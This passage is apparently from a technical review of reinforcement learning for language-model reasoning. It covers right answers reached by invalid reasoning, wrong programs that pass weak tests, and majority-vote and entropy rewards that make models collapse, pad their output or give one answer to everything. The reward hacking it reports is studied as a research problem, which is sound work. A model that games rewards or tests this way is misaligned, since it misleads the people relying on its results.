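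Some of the candidates look more like estimates than memories. One AIME problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, as well as 807, 808 and 810. A model could produce such a list by working out a rough proportion, without having seen the answer. Whether it estimates or remembers, the model can reach the answer without using the written steps, and training against an answer key rewards this as much as a derivation.

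Mang and colleagues compared ordinary Pass@N, which requires only one right answer in *N* attempts, with a verified version that also requires sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the model's verified score with 1,024 attempts was only 26.7%, a reported 31.2 points below its ordinary score. Training with rewards for following a problem-specific grading rubric raised the verified score to 62.6%.

More capable models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers chose 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only by flawed reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning. o4-mini, an OpenAI model released earlier that year, answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates are not typical, because the questions were chosen to invite flawed solutions. The counts also come from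 models that had already been trained, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning made miracle steps more common.

### The case for answer rewards

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models do better than untrained ones when each gets one attempt, but that the untrained models match and even outperform them when each gets many. Some researchers took this to mean that reinforcement learning only helps a model find sooner the answers it could already reach. Wen, Liu and colleagues responded to the paper in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), where they compared models before and after training and reached a more hopeful conclusion.

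Wen and colleagues replied that many of the untrained model's successes are luck. With 1,024 independent random guesses at a number from 0 to 999, the chance of at least one hit is 64%. A model can also reach the right answer by luck from a false assumption. In an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square. It then put the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although in the problem that point is the origin. These errors still led to the right answer, 480.

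Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, therefore counts only solutions with both a right answer and correct reasoning. If *D* of *G* rollouts meet this standard, the score for *K* attempts is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The second term is the chance that *K* rollouts drawn from the *G* in the group include none of the *D* good ones. In the group of eight, *D* is 3, so the score for two attempts is 64%. Ordinary Pass@K also counts the two flawed positives, so it gives 89%.

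They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. A smaller model judged each rationale three times. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

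The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, where the untrained model could already find valid solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also offer a proof of why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that a rollout reasons validly, *α* the chance that valid reasoning reaches the right answer, and *β* the chance that invalid reasoning does. The mean reward is then *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

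$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If *α* is greater than *β*, valid reasoning has a positive average advantage and invalid reasoning has a negative one. According to the theorem, each update then makes valid reasoning more likely. In the group of eight, *p* is 3/8, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2/5, so the formulas give average advantages of +0.77 for valid reasoning and −0.46 for invalid reasoning, as before.

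In their proof, Wen and colleagues assume that *α* exceeds *β*, which they call the Logic Prior. They argue that models learn enough knowledge and logic from their original training for valid reasoning to succeed more often than flawed reasoning. They also expect *β* to fall during training as false beliefs and lucky associations disappear, which would widen the gap and speed up the improvement.

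### When a shortcut is as reliable as reasoning

The Logic Prior is plausible for most problems with open-ended answers. But *β* is an average over every kind of invalid reasoning, and one shortcut can be far more reliable than the average. Suppose the training problems ask for the perimeters of triangles whose area and perimeter are the same number. Using the area formula by mistake then always gives the right answer. If that is the model's only mistake, *α* and *β* are both 1, every rollout earns the same reward, and training doesn't favor the valid method.

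Training can even favor a shortcut over a derivation. Suppose that half of a model's rollouts on such a triangle try to derive the third side and half use the area formula. The derivation is longer, and the model slips and gets a wrong answer in 30% of attempts, while the area formula always gives the right answer. Attempted derivations then have an average advantage of −0.42, and the area formula has +0.42. Training makes slips within a derivation rarer, but it also makes the model less likely to start one. The theorem does not capture this effect because it treats each rollout as a single unit and does not separate the choice of a method from how well the model carries it out.

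Varied problems can reverse the result. On triangles where the area formula gives a wrong answer, attempted derivations have an average advantage of +0.73. If the model cannot tell these triangles from the ones where the formula works, training initially makes the formula more likely only if it works on more than about 64% of all the triangles. A false rule is therefore most dangerous when the training problems are too similar to reveal its errors.

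The proof works for any property that correlates with right answers, not just validity. An earlier version of the paper shows this by replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short". If long rationales reach the right answer more often than short ones, training makes rationales longer. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why DeepSeek's model wrote more as training went on, and suggest that it may also explain why models overthink simple problems. By the same argument, training would make a confident tone or a habit of recalling answers more common if it correlated with right answers.

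Multiple-choice questions weaken the preference for valid reasoning, because guessing raises *β*. With *p* at 3/8 and *α* at 1, the difference between the two average advantages is 2.07 if invalid reasoning never succeeds, but 1.50 if it succeeds a quarter of the time, as blind guessing would with four choices. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a set of geometry problems raised accuracy by 12.0 points when the model had to produce the answer itself, but by only 5.6 points when it could choose from a list. They also cut rationales off partway and let the model continue several times. The same opening often led to different choices, which suggests that the written reasoning had not settled the answer.

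Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training can then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without example rationales, wrote output that was hard to read and mixed languages.

The researchers repeated the DAPO training and had the judge examine the rationales at different stages. After 400 steps, for most of the training questions they examined, the model gave the right answer almost every time. Yet on the median question, only about 70% of the right answers had correct reasoning. Once every rollout in a group has the right answer, every advantage is zero, so the remaining flaws in reasoning stay. The researchers concede that rewards based only on answers may never remove them.

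This meets half of the definition of an entrenched error, since more training of the same kind does not remove the flaws. It probably meets the other half on many questions too. If 30% of the rollouts on a question are now flawed positives, and the model originally answered that question correctly in fewer than 30% of its rollouts, flawed positives must have become more common. But the flaws on a question may differ, so this does not show that any one false method became entrenched.

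### Wrong programs that pass the tests

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. For code, the key is a set of tests, and a wrong program can pass a weak set. Unlike in a flawed positive, the answer itself is wrong but still earns the reward. Random grading mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, but the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

Wen and colleagues regard code as a domain where guessing rarely works, so they used ordinary Pass@K for it. A model trained with reinforcement learning beat its predecessor on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even when both were allowed many attempts per problem. The reliability of such results depends on the tests used to check solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two other public code benchmarks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks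 examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

Zhang ran a preregistered experiment on how weak tests affect training, fixing the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks. In five runs, the model earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per task. In another five, the reward depended on a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang then evaluated all the trained models on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

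When the original tests determined the reward, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set. Some of these programs were correct, because the larger set also contains faulty tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases and confirmed that 47.6% of the programs were wrong. On tasks that a simple check had flagged before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the positive credit went to programs that failed the larger set.

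Even so, the models trained on weak tests did almost as well on new tasks. They scored 0.20 percentage points lower on average, and the statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss Zhang had set in advance. But training had improved the models by less than 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizable part of the gain.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. If the model had been learning to exploit them, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as a trend. Zhang also sampled programs from untrained models and looked for 11 recurring wrong outputs. Nine of these were at least as common among the untrained models' wrong-but-passing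 programs as among those written during training. The model also had not settled on a single exploit, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs with the most frequent error were different.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the models were small. Two other models of similar size gave similar results, and the share did not grow even when they ran for 800 steps instead of 400. For one of the two, though, the longer test could easily have missed a modest increase.

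As with flawed positives, the total can grow even when the share stays constant. In the longer runs, the overall rate of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests rose for one model, by one of two estimates. Weak tests may therefore preserve a model's existing errors, and even make them somewhat more frequent, without introducing new ones.

### What the two sides measured

The results of Wen and colleagues and of Mang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because a model can learn to solve more problems validly while still reaching many right answers by invalid steps. CoT-Pass@K and verified Pass@N are the same measure under different names. Wen and colleagues used it to compare a model before and after training, and found an improvement. Mang and colleagues compared it with ordinary Pass@N for an already trained model, and found a large gap.

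The findings conflict more directly on the share of right answers that have flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that this share fell slowly but steadily during training, whereas Ding and colleagues found that it hardly changed. Both groups used the DAPO problems and similar training methods, so the difference probably comes from the starting models or the judges. Ding and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics, and Wen and colleagues with a general model more than four times as large. Both ended with a flawed share of around 30%, although they averaged it differently.

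The theorem's main conclusion can hold even if the flawed share stays constant. In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, flawed positives become more common, but valid solutions also grow from 28% to 42% of all rollouts, as the theorem predicts. If valid reasoning always reaches the right answer, the success rate of invalid reasoning, *β*, rises from 17% to 31%, whereas Wen and colleagues expected it to fall. If *β* had stayed at 17% and valid solutions had still grown to 42% of rollouts, the flawed share would have dropped to 19%.

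Invalid reasoning could become more successful for a bad reason, such as the spread of false rules and recalled answers that fit the training problems. It could also become more successful because gaps and small slips replace real errors. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues favors the second explanation. They fine-tuned the untrained model on rationales from different stages of reinforcement learning, including a set with right answers but reasoning that the judge found flawed. Flawed rationales from later stages generally produced better scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 than those from earlier stages. False rules that work only on the training problems would be unlikely to help on new examinations. Still, the scores were based only on final answers, and an average improvement could hide a few harmful rules among many minor flaws.

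## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Training with an answer key is limited to problems whose answers somebody knows. Two kinds of reward need no answer key. The first favors rollouts that agree with the model's other rollouts on the same problem, and the second favors text that the model was confident about. Both rest on the assumption that a model is usually right when it is sure. Where that assumption fails, the result is worse than flawed positives, because training makes the wrong answer itself more likely.

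### Voting on the answer

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a widely used form of majority-vote reward, in 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the problems it will be tested on, without their answers. TTRL repeats the vote after each GRPO update, so the pseudo-label (the winning answer) can change during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed the original set-up, with 64 rollouts per problem for the vote and 32 of them for the update.

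In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on ordinary training sets and called the method Self-Rewarded Training. Each step used 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems, and every readable answer counted as a vote. The vote adds no computation because reinforcement learning already needs a group of rollouts per problem.

In the group of eight rollouts from the previous section, five answered 30, so a vote would have given the same rewards as the key. Now suppose that five of the eight add the legs and answer 34, while three derive the right answer. Under the vote, each wrong rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one has −1.29. The key would reverse these signs, giving each wrong rollout −0.77 and each correct one +1.29.

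This happens less often than one might expect, at least early in training. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the training sets, training by voting worked about as well as training with an answer key. With the hardest set, the DAPO problems, voting reached about 75% of the accuracy that the answer key eventually produced. With all three sets, the model trained by voting was, at its best, roughly twice as accurate as the untrained model.

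### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, so they do not need a vote. One common measure is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token is certain. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.33. For a rollout *y* of *T* tokens in response to a problem *x*, the reward is the average entropy with a minus sign in front:

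$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, given the problem and the text so far. Unlike a vote, this reward depends on every token of the rationale. But it measures how predictable the steps are, so a false rule scores as well as a sound one if the model is equally confident in both.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence rewards with majority voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with each reward, after tuning the settings for each one separately.

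| Reward | What it measures | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | How far each next-token distribution is from uniform | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Token-level entropy | Average entropy, as above | The model repeated itself |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | The model repeated itself |
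| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens written | Answers became too short |

The last two kinds of failure follow from the arithmetic. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens and 0.00003 for 100, so a model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning. Averaging removes this advantage but lets a model raise its reward by padding. If a rationale has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, and the model adds 900 tokens of repeated text with a probability of 0.99 each, the geometric mean probability rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

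Entropy rewards also did worse than voting in a larger comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested five models on six benchmarks. Training with an entropy reward called RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, while training with TTRL, which uses voting, collapsed in 3. These counts exclude some severe losses. On a set of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, for example, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 5.2% with RENT and to 10.9% with TTRL.

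The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. He and colleagues found that it was one of the two rewards that degraded most slowly, and it did not collapse in one pass through the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that it collapsed in every combination of model and subject tested. Those models were trained longer and on only 1,024 problems, which may account for the difference.

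### How a lead becomes a certainty

The reason these rewards can entrench an error is easiest to see with majority voting. He and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a fixed reward *r*, the best policy multiplies the current probability of each rollout by *e* to the power *r*/β, then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

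$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Under a majority vote, *r* is 1 for rollouts with the leading answer and 0 for the rest. The first group's probabilities are therefore multiplied by *e*^(1/β) and the others by 1. If the leading answer starts with a total probability of *p*, then *Z* is *p* *e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*, and the new probability of the leading answer is

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

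This formula does not depend on the right answer, so each update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by *e*^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong.

Suppose that on the triangle problem 40% of rollouts give the wrong answer, 34, and 35% give the right one, 30. The rest give various other answers. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of answering 34 by 2.72.

| Updates | 34 (wrong, leading) | 30 (right) | All other answers |
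|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Training with an answer key from the same starting point would have raised the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.92 in three updates. The vote instead makes one of the two answers nearly certain because it started five percentage points ahead.

The formula gives a ceiling, because a real training step covers only part of the distance to the best policy. The value β = 1 is only for illustration. With β = 0.1, the ceiling after a single update is above 0.999, so in practice the speed at which the leading answer takes over depends more on the size of the training steps than on the ceiling.

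### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial leading answer converges to 1, assuming that this answer keeps its lead throughout training and that every update makes real progress in raising its probability. The convergence is geometric, meaning that the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. If every update reached its ceiling, that factor would approach *e*^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1.

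The theorem also shows that rollouts with the leading answer keep their relative probabilities from the original model, while all other rollouts disappear. Training therefore only sharpens the original distribution, and even a correct vote does not improve the reasoning behind the answer. In the original group of eight, where three rollouts derived 30 and two got it from the area formula, the model would end up answering 30 every time and still use the area formula in 40% of its rollouts. An answer key has the same weakness within a single problem, but it guarantees that the surviving answer is right.

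To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers started with 6.6% to 15.1% of the rollouts and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, without losing the lead at any point.

Ordinary training uses far fewer votes, often eight per problem in these experiments. With a lead of 0.40 to 0.35, eight votes will often favor the runner-up, which can then overtake the leading answer. The first assumption is weakest early in training, when several answers are still close. The theorem also considers each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can change the answers to others.

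### More votes for a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues divide the errors of a majority vote into two kinds. In the first, a small sample happens to favor an answer other than the model's most probable one, and sampling more rollouts makes this less likely. In the second, the model's most probable answer is itself wrong, which more rollouts cannot correct.

They work this out for problems with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single rollout is right and *m* the number of votes, with *m* odd so that there are no ties. If ρ falls short of one half by at least γ, then

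$$P(\text{the majority is wrong}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

As *m* grows, the right side approaches 1. If ρ exceeds one half by at least γ, the probability of a wrong majority is at most *e*^(−2*m*γ²), which approaches 0. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution shows how quickly the two cases diverge.

| Number of votes | Wrong majority if each rollout is right 40% of the time | Wrong majority if each rollout is right 60% of the time |
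|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 33 | 88% | 12% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The inequality is conservative. For 101 votes and a success rate of 40%, it guarantees only that the majority is wrong at least 87% of the time.

When the model favors a wrong answer, the right answer can still occasionally win a small vote. It would win about one time in four with 9 votes but only about one time in fifty with 101, so a larger vote pushes the model toward the error more consistently. The size of the majority does not show whether the answer is right, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of error generally cannot be identified without outside information.

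In practice, more votes can still help. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts, and using more rollouts made both the pseudo-labels and the model's progress steadier. The model was already right in 46.8% of its attempts on this set. At that accuracy, the vote could be right on most problems, since the correct answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one.

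Training the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%, had the opposite result. Nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The share of rollouts that agreed with the leading answer climbed toward 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but the run shows that agreement can grow even when almost no answers are correct.

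### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. also tested whether self-generated rewards correct mistakes or only strengthen existing preferences. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 rounds on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so these runs are evidence about confidence rewards, and majority voting might behave differently.

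When the model always chose the most probable token, its answers before and after training differed in correctness on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, correct or not.

Training favored confident answers in every case, and the three exceptions show that results improved or worsened depending on whether those answers were correct. On the two problems that improved, the model's default answer was wrong but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, so training moved the default answer toward it. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

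The 12% rate is imprecise because it comes from only one model and 25 problems. But the result meets the definition of an entrenched error more directly than most in this field. On the problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the error became more probable, and a hundred rounds of training did not remove it.

### Problems lost behind a rising average

Lin and colleagues compared the share of right answers on each problem before and after TTRL. They called a problem "degraded" if the model could initially solve it but its accuracy dropped, and "learned" if it went, as they describe it, from zero to one. The results for MATH-500 differ greatly between models. The last column gives the average accuracy on the whole set.

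| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

The Llama model got worse at more than half of the problems even though its average rose by 8 points, so looking only at the average would have made training seem to be going well. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sharpening, meaning that the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B lost little because its votes were mostly right from the start.

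Comparing degraded with learned problems makes the losses look larger relative to the gains than they were. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while learning only 0.4% of the problems, so the learned category must leave out nearly all the improvement, apparently because it excludes problems that went from occasional to regular success. If the Llama model had ended with no right answers on any of its degraded problems, its average could not have exceeded 46.2%, yet it reached 52.1%. Assuming both figures describe the same stage of training, the model must still have solved many of these problems some of the time, though less reliably than before.

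Lin and colleagues took the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong and measured how often the right answer won the vote at each stage of training. For the Llama model on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the time at the start and almost never by the final third. Some decline was inevitable because they selected problems that ended badly. The high starting figure is more surprising, because it means that on many of these problems the right answer was winning before it lost its lead to a wrong one.

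They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win the vote, the Correct-Answer Extinction Window. While the winning answer was still changing from step to step, 41.1% of the Llama model's rollouts on MATH-500 were correct. Once it had settled, only 3.3% were. Problems that entered the degraded category rarely recovered, because once a wrong answer leads by a wide margin, correct rollouts are too rare to win a vote and the update formula gives each one a negative advantage.

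The window closed sooner on harder problems. The effect was weaker in stronger models and may also depend on the training method. Wang and colleagues used the same Llama model and benchmark but updated the model differently. They found that the trained model still solved about 90% of the problems that the initial vote had solved, as well as some that the vote had missed. The two studies measure somewhat different things, since a problem can lose many correct rollouts and still count as solved.

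### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Over a full training run, these effects usually make accuracy rise and then fall. He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with rewards from majority voting and another with rewards from the answer key. At first, the two models did about equally well on three competition tests, and the model trained by voting was sometimes ahead. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The share of rollouts to which the vote and the key would have given the same reward also fell.

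To test whether better settings would prevent this, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five different rewards. Some choices delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every run declined eventually. They then combined the settings that had helped into one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They suggest that the limitation may be fundamental. The tuning experiments used a small model, so they do not show how long a much stronger one would last.

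Other groups found the same pattern with other models. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose abruptly. Qwen3-14B-Base, twice the size of their main model, also collapsed on these problems. On the easier MATH problems, the main model collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

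The effect of the training problems also appears in a comparison by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 71.2% on MATH-500 beforehand, on two sets of problems:

| Training problems | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| DAPO | 73.4% | 83.6% |

Voting produced most of the benefit of an answer key on the easier set, but less than a fifth of it on the harder one. In the training curves, runs with majority voting, entropy and self-certainty rewards collapsed on both sets.

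How long a run lasts also depends on the starting model. He and colleagues trained several models by majority voting on the DAPO problems. The majority answer had stopped matching the answer key by step 40 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Agreement stayed above 80% throughout for a version of the Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's rationales. Rahman and colleagues found that voting helped only models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

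Rahman and colleagues also found that prior training could change the outcome. Majority voting did not improve Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but it did improve the base version of the same model after they had trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked rationales. When they used the same problems without the rationales, voting no longer produced substantial gains. This fits the sharpening account, since a model that reasons better beforehand is more likely to have a right answer as its most common one.

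### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues read their collapsed model's outputs to see how it was earning such high rewards. After 1,200 steps, it answered 1 to every problem. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash, and then a boxed final answer of 1. Its responses to other problems contained different fragments. Before training, it had started the same problem sensibly, by working out that 44 is the largest whole number whose square is below 2023.

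They point out that this is an optimal solution to the training task. If every rollout on every problem gives the same answer, every vote is unanimous and every rollout earns the maximum reward. Training with an answer key would reward this behavior only on the few problems whose answer is 1. Repeating one answer is also much easier to learn than mathematics, and it works just as well on problems the model has never seen.

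A model can come to give the same answer to every problem because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Once one answer becomes slightly more common across problems, it starts to win votes on problems where no answer has a clear lead, and each win makes it more common still. A convergence proof that treats problems separately does not predict this. If each problem kept its own initial leading answer, the model would give thousands of different answers, many of them right.

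Sensible reasoning can survive into this stage. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a model trained by majority voting. The problem was to write the nested fraction

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

in lowest terms as *m*/*n* and find *m* + *n*. The model simplified it correctly to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142. It then wrote "Thus, the value of m+n is 0". A model trained with an entropy reward got into a loop on the same problem and repeated text until it reached the length limit.

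Zhang and colleagues use this single problem to illustrate how models exploit the reward. A model that ended every rationale with 0 would earn full reward on every problem however good its working was, just like the model that always answered 1. Valid steps followed by an answer that contradicts them are the reverse of a flawed positive. The vote covers only the final answer, so the reward doesn't require the answer to follow from the rationale. The STaR model showed a similar mismatch when its rationale supported an airport but its answer was "train station".

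### Why small training sets often survive

Collapse is much less common when the model trains on few problems. He and colleagues ran majority voting for 600 steps on random subsets of the DAPO problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more consistently collapsed. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Repetition does not explain the collapse, because the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

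Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation based on training a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem. This made every advantage zero, so learning stopped before the model found one answer it could give to every problem. A large set always has more problems on which the rollouts disagree, so training continues to reward agreement. They suspect that small sets also cause more local changes in the model. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

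Stable answers can still be wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Early in training, the majority vote was right on one or two of them. After 100 steps, the majority vote was wrong on all 32, and agreement was still growing. By the definition used here, these errors were entrenched. Yet the model's scores on the 2024 AIME and AMC problems went up.

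They found a similar effect when they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the most confident rollout was usually wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two problems had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, when the model trained on them directly, so they were atypical in that the model already leaned toward the right answer.

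These results conflict less with the collapse on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the problems where training reinforced the majority's wrong answers, while He and colleagues measured it on other problems. Training on a wrong majority answer can entrench the error on one problem and still strengthen habits that help on others, such as finishing the calculation or putting the answer in the expected form. Whether the harm spreads depends on whether the errors on different problems cancel out or add up.

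## When errors cancel and when they add up

The convergence theorem for majority voting treats each problem separately, so it predicts that training on votes can only make a model's most common answer more common. Two results do not fit this prediction. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problems without an answer key, the share of its majority answers that were right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a model by voting on one set of problems and tested it on another. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

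Wilson and colleagues explain such results by looking at many problems together. A model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an error on one problem matters only as far as it changes the combined update. Unrelated errors largely cancel, while errors that push the parameters in the same direction accumulate. Error coherence is the degree to which errors push in the same direction. This explanation is the strongest argument that wrong training signals often do little harm.

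### What one problem contributes

GRPO computes a gradient for every problem in a batch, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more likely. It then adds up the gradients and changes the parameters once. In the main experiment by Wilson and colleagues, each training step covered 256 problems with 16 rollouts each.

A problem's own gradient has little effect on the model's output for that problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along it had less than twice the effect of an equal step along the gradient of a different problem. In a large batch, most of the change in the output for a problem therefore comes from the other problems. A problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of that change on two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 or 128 problems, and for 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a batch of 64.

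A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on how the model answers the problem it labels. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the voting update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them, because the gradients from the rest of the batch outweighed the gradient from the wrong label.

Whether the combined update helps depends on how the gradients add. A person who takes 100 one-meter steps in random directions ends up about 10 meters from the start, but 100 steps in one direction cover 100 meters. For *B* gradients of typical length *s*, the length of the sum is given by

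$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \Big\rVert^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

Here ρ is the coherence, roughly the average cosine between two of the gradients. A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The sum grows with the square root of *B* if ρ is zero, but eventually grows in proportion to *B* if ρ is positive, however small.

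Before training, the answer-key gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base had a coherence of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors, meaning the differences between the voting gradients and the answer-key gradients, had a coherence of only 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. Even a coherence of 0.022 makes the sum of 256 gradients 2.6 times as long as if they were unrelated.

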